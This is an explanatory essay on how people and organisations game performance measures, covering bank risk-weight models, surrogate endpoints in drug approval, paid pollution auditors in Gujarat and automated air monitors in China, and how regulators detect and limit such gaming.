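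A naive decision-maker, who has only seen data from before the rule, sets the weight β to 1. Her error is 1, the same as if she ignored the reading. If she re-estimates the weight after each response, it settles at about 0.68, the weight that best fits the data it generates, and her error is 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens her use of the data, because 0.68 fits the current data best, and it improves the data by reducing gaming.

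Whoever sets the weight has to commit to the lower value, because later data will seem to justify a higher one. With β at 0.59, agents game less, and a regression on the new data gives 0.74. If she raises the weight to match, the gaming returns. A regulator's analysts could correctly find every year that the reading predicts better than its weight in the rules implies, but that alone is no reason to raise the weight.

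The gain over repeated re-estimation is modest in this example, about 9% of the error, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large when the agents with the best natural actions are the worst at gaming. In that case, the best weight can even exceed the naive one, though it stays below any positive weight at which re-estimation would settle. The result disappears if everyone games equally well, because the decision-maker can then subtract the gaming. It can reverse if she values gaming ability itself, as a college might if the skill of preparing for an entrance test also helped students in their courses. Competition also makes the advice hard to follow, because a single bank that underweights credit data loses business to banks that don't, but a regulator usually has no competitors.

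### Does the measure still track the goal?

Trials with small sums may miss tricks that agents discover only after years of practice. *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes a check for criteria already in use. It compares the association between a measure and the organization's true goal before and after the measure is rewarded. If the association weakens, the measure is distorted. In the call centre, closed calls become a poorer guide to solved problems once pay depends on them, because branches then differ in how readily they hang up as well as in competence.

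If overall incentives have not weakened, the test can also distinguish wasteful gaming from honest work done in the wrong proportions. This version uses the covariance, which, unlike the correlation, depends on how widely the figures vary. Gaming that only adds variation unrelated to the goal lowers the correlation but leaves the covariance unchanged. Both fall if the agents who inflate their readings most also neglect the goal most.

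Courty and Marschke applied their test to agencies that trained poor people for jobs under the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. The programme's stated goal was to raise employment and earnings, but as *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) points out, its standards measured their levels after training. An agency could therefore score higher by enrolling someone who would have found a good job anyway than by helping a long-term unemployed person into a poorly paid one. Officials adjusted the standards for the sort of people each agency enrolled, and Marschke (2008) investigates how this affected enrolment.

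The evidence of distortion in these data is modest. Courty and Marschke call their results consistent with distortion, and Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe the support as weak. One possible reason is that the measures were poor from the start, which a test for deterioration can't detect. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the programme's short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to its long-run effects.

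In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke found that agencies in the same programme reported their outcomes strategically to increase their awards, and that this damaged the programme's real goal as well as changing the reported figures. Heckman and colleagues, however, found that the gains and losses from choosing easily placed applicants were small. Smith reviewed the evidence and concluded that the standards prompted attempts to game them and did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings.

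Anyone who repeats the test also has to know what agents were rewarded for, because an analyst who gets the date or size of a reward wrong will compare the wrong periods. Courty and Marschke warn that earlier studies of the programme, including their own, relied on federal guidelines, which gave an incomplete and possibly misleading account of the incentives. They use the policies of individual states instead.

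### Bonuses based on residual income

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to company boards. Residual income is a firm's operating profit after tax, minus a charge for the capital it uses. At a charge of 10%, a firm that earns €12 million on €100 million of capital has a residual income of €2 million. In the 1990s many American firms began to base directors' bonuses on Economic Value Added, a trademarked version of this measure. Sloof and van Praag took shareholders' returns relative to those of other firms as the goal, and compared them with yearly changes in residual income.

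In firms that adopted the measure, the average correlation fell from 0.295 in the eight years before adoption to 0.070 in the eight years after. In a comparison group of firms of similar size and industry, it rose slightly, from 0.012 to 0.104. The two changes differ by 0.317, which looks like strong evidence of distortion.

But firms were more likely to adopt the measure if it happened to track their shareholder returns well, and an unusually high correlation tends to fall back whether or not anyone games the measure. So Sloof and van Praag formed a second comparison group with the same correlations before adoption. Against that group, the relative fall was 0.164, about half as large. Over ten years instead of eight, it was 0.093, which chance could explain. An overseer who picks a criterion because it did well in past data should expect a similar fall even without gaming, and should subtract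 it before concluding that anyone has gamed the criterion.

The evidence that directors gamed the measure, as opposed to working hard at the wrong things, is less convincing than the main result. The covariance fell significantly in adopting firms relative to comparison firms, but mostly because it rose in the comparison firms, from 1.04 to 4.29 in the industry-matched group. In the adopting firms it fell only from 1.71 to 0.93, a change that chance could easily explain. The conclusion that directors gamed the measure therefore depends on the assumption that the adopting firms would otherwise have seen the same rise. Sloof and van Praag say that the measure may still be less distorted than the alternatives.

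A successful criterion can also weaken the association between its readings and the goal. Suppose a reading equals true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, and true quality varies across branches with a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between reading and quality is 15/√(15² + 10²) ≈ 0.83. If a sanction forces the worst branches to improve until the standard deviation of quality is only 4 points, the correlation drops to 0.37 and the covariance from 225 to 16, although nobody has gamed anything. An overseer who looked only at these statistics would scrap a criterion that had worked, so she also needs to know whether average quality has risen.

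### A second test with no consequences

An audit measure can supply that information. It measures the same goal as the criterion, but nobody is rewarded or penalized based on it, so there is little reason to game it. American schools are the best-known case.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test whose results earned some schools cash rewards and exposed others to sanctions. Samples of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared results on the two tests in a 1998 RAND report. In two years, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the median to about the 77th percentile of the original distribution, but their reading scores on NAEP did not improve. Mathematics scores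 rose on both tests, but over four years the gains on the state test were roughly four times as large.

Real learning of material that only the state test covered might explain some of the gap, but it can't easily explain a large gain in reading that did not appear on another reading test. Low effort on a test without consequences doesn't explain much either. If pupils tried equally little each time, every score would be lower but the gains would be the same. An audit measure can therefore be less accurate than the criterion and still be useful, as long as its faults stay constant.

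The economist Derek Neal argued in 2013 that schools need separate tests for incentives and for measurement, because the two purposes need opposite designs. A test that compares this year's pupils with last year's has to repeat questions or at least keep a familiar format, which lets teachers drill pupils in that format. A test that decides teachers' pay should change its questions and format every year, even if its scores then can't be compared over time. It can still rank pupils against others who started from the same level, which is enough for awarding bonuses. The test that tracks progress can stay the same from year to year, as long as no rewards or penalties depend on its scores.

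In the call centre, the overseer could keep fining branches according to her call-backs and pay an outside firm to interview a separate sample of customers at length. She would have to ignore the interviews when setting fines, even if a branch's results were damning. Branches would still have a slight reason to influence the interviews, since bad results may lead her to change the criterion for everyone. But each branch would bear only a small part of that consequence, and any customer it pleaded with would be unlikely to be interviewed.

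### Gaming that moves elsewhere

Making a criterion more accurate can achieve almost nothing, because agents compensate where the overseer doesn't check. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal documented this in a 2017 paper on company taxes in Ecuador. The tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with information from third parties, such as their customers, and notified those that had declared too little.

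The firms that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, and they tended to match the authority's estimate when the letter included one. They also raised their declared costs, which third parties could not verify as easily, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Because the tax falls on profit, the authority gained very little. At a tax rate of 25%, an extra $1,000 of declared revenue would yield $250 if declared costs stayed the same, but with $960 of extra costs it yields $10.

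Courty and Marschke's test would miss this if the analyst treated true revenue as the goal. Declared revenue had moved closer to the third-party figures, so the criterion would appear to be improving, and only the tax paid shows the failure. An analyst has to compare the criterion with the final goal rather than with an intermediate quantity that the criterion measures well.

In the cost model, such displacement would appear in the off-diagonal entries of C. The Kenyan experiment found a few such effects. For example, when the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. But about 95% of the estimated cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers set them all to zero when they built their rules. A trial large enough to measure the direct response may be too small to detect displacement, so an overseer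 should consider where displacement is likely before she starts. In the call centre, branches under the call-back rule might stop answering calls from customers whose problems look difficult. Since call-backs reach only people who got through, she should record unanswered calls from the first day to get a clean baseline.

### When to revise a criterion and when to retire it

An overseer with an audit measure can compare how much it and the criterion have each risen since adoption. Suppose her call-backs show the share of problems solved rising from 60% to 80%, and the outside interviews also started at 60%. If the interview figure is now 75%, most of the improvement is real and she should keep the rule. If it is 65%, three quarters of the apparent gain is inflation, but customers are still better off than before, so she should reduce the weight of the reading or block the particular trick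 that branches are using. If it is 55%, she should suspend the fine even without a replacement, unless branches outside the scheme have deteriorated just as much. She can get these comparison branches by introducing the rule in stages.

Small audits cannot support such decisions. With 200 interviews in each round, a rise from 60% to 65% is only about one standard error, so an overseer could not distinguish it from no change. With 1,200 per round, the same rise would be about two and a half standard errors. The overseer should include the cost of those interviews in the cost of the criterion from the start, because if she can't afford to check a rule, she won't know when to stop using it.

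Displacement requires a different fix. The revenue data in Ecuador were sound, so discarding them would not have helped. The tax authority needed to check costs as well, or to tie the sanction to total profit. If neither is feasible, threatening fines based on the one verifiable figure may not be worth the expense of enforcement.

Organizations should expect to make such changes repeatedly. *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) proposes an evolutionary model of how organizations manage their measures as they discover gaming. A replacement needs its own trial, since organizations can learn little from the old criterion's record about how hard the new one is to fake.

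A retired measure may still be useful for auditing its successor. In the model from the Kenyan study, behaviour returns to its natural level when its weight falls to zero, so a measure that agents used to game can become informative again. It will then also start to look like a good criterion. If the overseer reinstates it at full weight for that reason, she repeats the cycle in the retraining simulation, where the error was largest each time the easily faked behaviour came back into the rule.

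## Choosing between accurate criteria and criteria that are hard to game

An overseer whose best measure is easy to fake can give it less weight, as Frankel and Kartik recommend. She may also have another measure that is less informative but harder to game. Bank supervisors and drug regulators have had to choose between these two kinds of measure for decades. For banks, the measure that is harder to game is crude because it treats safe and reckless loans alike. For drugs, it is whether patients live longer or feel better, which can take years and thousands of patients to find out.

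### Risk weights and the banks that estimate them

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other debt and partly with capital, which is its shareholders' money. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more defaults. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue leave others to bear part of the loss. Supervisors therefore set a minimum. They can stop a bank that falls below it from paying dividends, or eventually close the bank.

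In 1988 the Basel Committee, which drafts common standards for bank supervisors in many countries, introduced risk weights. The supervisor multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, adds up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and requires capital of at least 8% of that total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 needed €8 of capital. Because every company had the same weight, banks could lend to riskier ones at higher interest without needing more capital. Under Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could instead use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. Banks know their borrowers better than supervisors do, so in principle this measure is more accurate, but it also gives every bank a reason to prefer low estimates, because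 they reduce the capital it needs.

Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved these banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates set its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares estimates for the same firm in the same year and finds that they were 22 to 29% lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on them. The averages for 2008 to 2012 show which estimates were wrong.

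| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimated probability of default | Actual default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate sets capital | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.8% |
| Estimate does not set capital | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.9% |

Under the formula, required capital rises fastest at low default probabilities, so understating risk saves the most capital on the loans that look safest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. At the actual rate, those loans would have needed €6.10 of capital per €100 instead of €1.90. Behn and colleagues estimate the shortfall across all unsecured lending in the sample at €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital the rules then required. Banks with little capital to spare understated risk the most.

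The error was concentrated in loans made after the reform, so banks did not simply lower their risk estimates for old loans once the rule applied, which supervisors would have noticed. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions of a borrower that nobody could check. Or the bank whose model gave a firm the lowest risk estimate may have won its business, which would make estimates too low without anyone intending it. Behn and colleagues think the understatement was more likely deliberate, mainly because banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The shortfall in capital is the same under either explanation.

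The models used to set capital requirements still ranked borrowers by risk slightly better than those that were not, even though their risk estimates were too low. A supervisor who scrapped them would lose that ranking.

American data, measured against a different benchmark, point the same way. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank reported its own estimate for the same borrower in the same quarter, and they compared 15 banks' estimates with the median for each loan. One bank was on average 25% below the median and another 69% above it. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, against a median of only 0.7%. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less.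 It also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences in banks' appetite for risk can't explain it.

The median of other banks' estimates can itself be wrong, so these results can't show whose estimates were correct. The two research teams also disagree about where the incentive is strongest. Behn and colleagues expect most understatement on safe loans, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos expect it on risky loans, where a bank needs a larger change to save the same amount. Each team finds the pattern it expected, probably in part because the German study looks mainly at proportional errors and the American one at errors in percentage points, which are naturally larger when the probability of default is high. Still, because the hypothesis that banks understate risk to save capital can fit both patterns,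 either pattern supports it less than the comparison of identical borrowers does.

### One balance sheet, two ratios

The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, without risk weights. The official version also counts some commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. The international minimum is 3%.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of unsecured company loans, €550 million of capital and no other assets. Estimated honestly, the typical borrower's probability of default is 0.54%, which gives a risk weight of 76%. The bank prefers a model that puts it at 0.38%, which gives 65%. Behn and colleagues use these figures to show what understating the probability by 29% means for the median loan. The example leaves out the extra buffers that real banks must hold.

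| | Honest model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 76% | 65% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €7.6 billion | €6.5 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio (minimum 8%) | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Leverage ratio (minimum 3%) | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The bank now meets the risk-weighted requirement it had failed because it changed its model, even though it has no more capital and its borrowers are no safer. Its leverage ratio stays at 5.5%. To raise that ratio, the bank would have to issue shares, keep profits it could have paid out, or lend less, and each of these would deprive shareholders of something they want.

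But the bank passes the leverage test in both columns, so the test does not catch this understatement. The test requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule only when the average risk weight is below 37.5%, because 8% of 37.5% is 3%. It therefore limits gaming, but a bank whose true average is 76% can halve its reported risk before reaching that limit.

For a bank with very safe loans, the same ratio is too strict and can encourage the bank to take more risk. If every loan has an accurate risk weight of 20%, the risk-weighted rule requires €1.60 of capital per €100 of loans, while the leverage ratio requires €3. The bank can then earn more interest by moving about 22% of its lending into loans with a weight of 100%, without needing more capital under either rule. In a 2017 working paper for the European Central Bank, Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found, both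 in their model and in data on EU banks, that a leverage requirement led the banks it constrained to take somewhat more risk, but that the additional capital more than offset this. American regulators were more worried about the side effect, and in November 2025 they relaxed the leverage standard for the largest banks, arguing that it should serve as a backstop and not discourage banks from holding safe government bonds.

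In a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England reported that the leverage ratio had been better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing large banks that failed in the 2008 crisis from those that survived. But most countries had no leverage requirement before the crisis, so most banks had no reason to manage that ratio. Its record is therefore limited evidence of how well it would work once banks had to meet it.

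Banks can also manipulate the leverage ratio, since it shares its numerator with the risk-weighted ratio. *The Theory of Financial Stability Meets Reality* (Boyarchenko, Hachem and Kleymenova, 2025) points out that models of ideal regulation ignore the discretion that accounting standards give banks over their reports. At the end of 2022, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank reported about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules allowed it to leave out of that figure about $15 billion of losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. The bank failed the following March. Adding the leverage ratio as a second check could not have revealed these losses, because both ratios omitted them.

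### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's output floor, agreed in 2017, addresses the problem more directly than the leverage ratio does. As ACCA's *UK’s new Basel 3.1 capital accord* explains, a bank must use the higher of two figures: the risk-weighted assets from its approved methods, or 72.5% of the figure given by the standardised weights. The standardised weight for a company without a credit rating is generally 100%. In the balance-sheet example, the floor is therefore €7.25 billion, and the bank with the optimistic model has a ratio of 7.6% instead of 8.5%, so it fails the requirement, as it should. The model still saves the bank a little capital, since an honest estimate of its risk-weighted assets would have been €7.6 billion, but the floor removes about two thirds of the gain from understating risk.

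Above the floor, the model's ranking of borrowers still affects capital. Once the floor constrains the bank, replacing a loan to a risky unrated company with a loan to a safe one doesn't reduce required capital, so the floor has a milder form of the leverage ratio's side effect. The floor also depends on the standardised weights being roughly right on average.

The EU has applied the floor since January 2025. It began at 50% and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans. Britain published its final rules on 20 January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). The British floor reaches its full level in 2030. One reason for the reform, according to the Bank of England's *PS1/26* (2026), was what the Basel Committee called a "worrying degree of variability"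 in how banks calculated risk weights.

The United States is considering a more drastic solution. Its largest banks already calculate their capital requirements by both methods and must meet the stricter one. In March 2026 regulators replaced an abandoned 2023 plan with a proposal that would end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Banks could still use models for trading risks, without an output floor, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. The comment period ran until 18 June 2026, and Holland & Knight (2026) still described the rules as proposals that month.

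A government can set a low threshold even for a criterion that banks find hard to game, so removing the models does not by itself make the requirement strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* reports that the new method would raise required capital at the largest banks by 1.6%, but that other recent rules would more than offset this. Regulators project that the changes together would reduce required capital by 5.6 to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank.

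### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for survival or health in a drug trial, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour size for survival. Researchers can often measure it in every patient within weeks. To reliably detect a fall in deaths from 8% to 6%, a trial needs about 5,000 patients, most of whom will survive whichever treatment they get. But if regulators approve drugs that move a surrogate, companies will look for compounds and doses that move it, regardless of their other effects, and they can do this without falsifying anything.

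In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to survivors who had few symptoms or none. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether treating these survivors saved lives. Its investigators were so confident of a benefit that they originally planned a one-sided statistical test, which does not look for harm.

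The investigators first gave patients a drug openly, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats it suppressed to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). All 63 would have counted as successes under the surrogate, suppression of extra beats, because the trial had admitted only patients who responded.

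A drug's effect on survival can be written as

total effect = a·s + d,

where a is the change it makes in the surrogate, s is what each unit of that change does for survival, and d is everything the drug does by other routes. The association between extra beats and death in untreated patients is poor evidence for s, because a damaged heart may cause both. It is no evidence at all for d, which untreated patients can't reveal. In CAST a was large, but the drugs could themselves provoke fatal rhythms, and d outweighed any good that the suppression did. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, ended early after 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest within two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

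Even a surrogate with a good record can fail when a new drug has a different d. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent deaths. Torcetrapib, which works by another mechanism, also lowered LDL cholesterol and raised the supposedly protective HDL. But in a trial of about 15,000 people that ended ahead of schedule in 2006, 93 people taking torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the control group. The regulator therefore has to validate a surrogate for each type of drug as well as each disease, and it has no data to do this for a truly new type.

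### Approve now, confirm later

If the drug works, waiting for survival data also means that some patients die whom it could have saved. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for serious conditions. A company may sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib this way in 2001, and later evidence confirmed that it worked as well as the early results had suggested.

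The arrangement protects patients only if the trial finishes and the FDA acts on the results. While a drug is on sale, its maker gains little from quickly finishing a trial that might have unfavorable results. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by then had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

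The FDA could also be slow to act on trial results. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found early births in 11.0% of those who took the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also found no benefit for the babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it, and the approval ended in April 2023.

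In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval. The FDA must now set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and companies must report progress every six months. The FDA can also penalize companies that fail to pursue the trial diligently, and a shorter procedure has replaced the old hearings on withdrawal. The FDA first used that procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma. It took about seven months from formal notice to the decision in February 2024, compared with thirty months for the equivalent stage with Makena. In Pepaxto's confirmatory trial, patients on the drug went a median of 6.8 months without their disease worsening, against 4.9 months on the comparison drug, but survived a median of 19.8 months, against 25.0. The difference in survival could have been due to chance, but the longer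 time without worsening, the surrogate measure that would have counted in the drug's favour, was unlikely to be.

In a 2024 paper in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. They had more than five years of follow-up for the 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 of these (63%) to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%).

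The gap between 63% and 43% arises partly because a confirmatory trial may also use a surrogate. Of 48 conversions in a longer period, the FDA based 19 on overall survival and 21 on the time before the disease worsened, the measure that had made Pepaxto look better than it was. The drugs outside the 43% may still help patients, because some trials were too small to detect longer survival, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which hides part of its effect. But a conversion rate is a poor estimate of how often drugs given accelerated approval help patients.

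### When to add a backstop and when to wait

A bank supervisor can't wait for a bank to fail, because failure is what she wants to prevent, and failures are too rare to judge one bank by. She needs an accurate measure, with a crude one as a backstop. The crude measure has to be hard for the bank to improve, and it should not rely on the same inputs as the accurate one. Its threshold matters just as much. The gap between an honest bank's reading and the backstop is the amount of gaming the supervisor tolerates. If she closes that gap, the crude measure becomes the binding constraint, and banks have an incentive to exploit what it misses. The output floor does better here than the leverage ratio because it varies with the type of lending, which leaves a smaller gap.

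The call-centre overseer could keep her call-backs and also investigate any branch whose staff average more than 60 closed calls a shift, since staff who solve every problem close only 40. A branch that had learned to get customers to give favourable answers could lower its average only by closing fewer calls, and it would lose the euro it earns for each one. She should investigate before fining, because a branch with unusually easy calls could also exceed 60.

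Drug regulators can wait, and whether they should depends on what a bad drug does in the meantime. Suppose a share q of drugs that pass on a surrogate truly help, each giving a benefit B per year, while the rest do harm H per year. Early approval makes the good drugs available T years sooner and leaves the bad ones on sale for D years. It is worthwhile if

q·B·T > (1 − q)·H·D.

Liu and colleagues' 43% can serve as a rough q, though the true share may be higher. In their study, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6. With the earlier figures as D and T, early approval is worthwhile only if a bad drug does less than about 12% as much harm as a good one does good. With the later figures, the limit is about 75%. Faster withdrawal can therefore justify approvals that would otherwise be too risky.

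For a cancer that kills within months and has no other treatment, B is large and the patient loses little by taking a useless drug unless it is toxic. The patients in CAST mostly felt well, had a good chance of surviving without the drugs, and would have taken them for years. For patients like them, the regulator should wait for mortality results from a trial before allowing the drug into general use.

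## Who takes the measurement and who pays for it

The German banks that understated their borrowers' risk produced the number that set their own capital requirement. The same problem can arise with a criterion that needs no model, such as the amount of dust in a factory's smoke, because somebody still has to take a sample at the chimney and write down the result. If that person depends on the factory for work, the regulator may learn only what the factory's managers want reported.

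Suppose the call-centre overseer has no staff to ring customers back, so she tells each branch to hire a survey firm and send her the result. Her threshold is still 70% of calls solved. A branch that solves 20% can now look for a firm willing to report 72%, and a firm that insists on reporting 20% will lose its clients. In terms of the vector example, the branch has gained a third kind of effort, buying a report, which raises the reading as much as the branch likes and does nothing for customers.

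### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, set up a scheme of this kind. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. Because the court foresaw conflicts of interest, it required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

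Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid too little for proper audits. For a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The pollution control board thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

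The researchers and the board then tried a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, for the audits of 2009 and 2010. They changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
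- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, at the same outlets and with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

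### What the auditors reported

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. They did this without warning the auditors, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, but only 41% met it in the repeat measurements.

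Most of the auditors' dust readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat measurements did not cluster there. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke only as much as the law demands, or the government setting the limit at a level that plants already met. The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the audits did, so some auditors probably gave clean plants a standard figure without measuring anything.

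| | Plant hires auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, audits | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: excess of compliant readings in audits over repeats | 29 points | 5 points |
| All pollutants: average audit reading minus repeat, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the repeat measurements, the estimated improvement was somewhat smaller. Few plants had both kinds of data, so that estimate could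 be due to chance.

### What the plants emitted

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

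The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant that honestly reported a small violation therefore risked little punishment. Better audits could change plants' behaviour only because the board already punished severe violations, and the change came mainly from plants that faced severe penalties.

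The average reduction is sensitive to a few very high readings at plants under the old arrangement. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

The reform's estimated cost is about $1,300 per plant, including some of the cost of cleaning up, and its estimated benefit is a tentative $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. A two-year trial also doesn't establish how long the arrangement would last, because the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

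### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat measurements, because every plant under the new arrangement got all four. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although any other change that affected only these plants at the same time would look the same. There is weaker evidence that the repeat measurements also mattered. Auditors at plants under the old arrangement reported more accurately after the engineers had rechecked one of their plants, probably because they realised it could happen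 again.

A simple inequality shows why the changes may need each other. An auditor who cares only about money will falsify a report if

s + g > p·L,

where s is what he saves by not doing the work, g is what the plant gives him for a good report, p is the chance that somebody catches him, and L is what he then loses. The plant need not offer a bribe, because g includes next year's contract.

A higher fee gives the auditor more to lose, which raises L, but if nobody repeats his measurements, p is close to zero and he can keep the money without doing the work. Repeat measurements raise p, but g stays high while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment removes future contracts from g, but it does not make the auditor use the laboratory if the laboratory charges more than his fee.

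Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant in travel and samples. The highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500 rupees, so the accuracy bonus alone would not have persuaded an auditor who cared only about money to measure anything. Auditors must also have feared losing their certificate or future assignments, or else some preferred to do the job properly once they could afford to.

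### Automatic monitors in China

A government can also try to automate measurement so that no person records the readings. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to a central government that judged local leaders partly on the results. In the 2010s, the central government built a national network of automatic monitors.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after each city automated its reporting. Cities automated on different days, and there is no reason to expect actual pollution to jump on the day a city changes its reporting system. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed at the higher level. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had shown only about three quarters of the true level.

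Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities. New instruments could read higher than old ones without any cheating, but that would not easily explain this pattern. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so they had probably been buying too little protection when they relied on the earlier figures.

Automation made it harder to enter a false number, but city officials still ran the stations and could change the air that reached the sensor. A common trick was to spray water nearby. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

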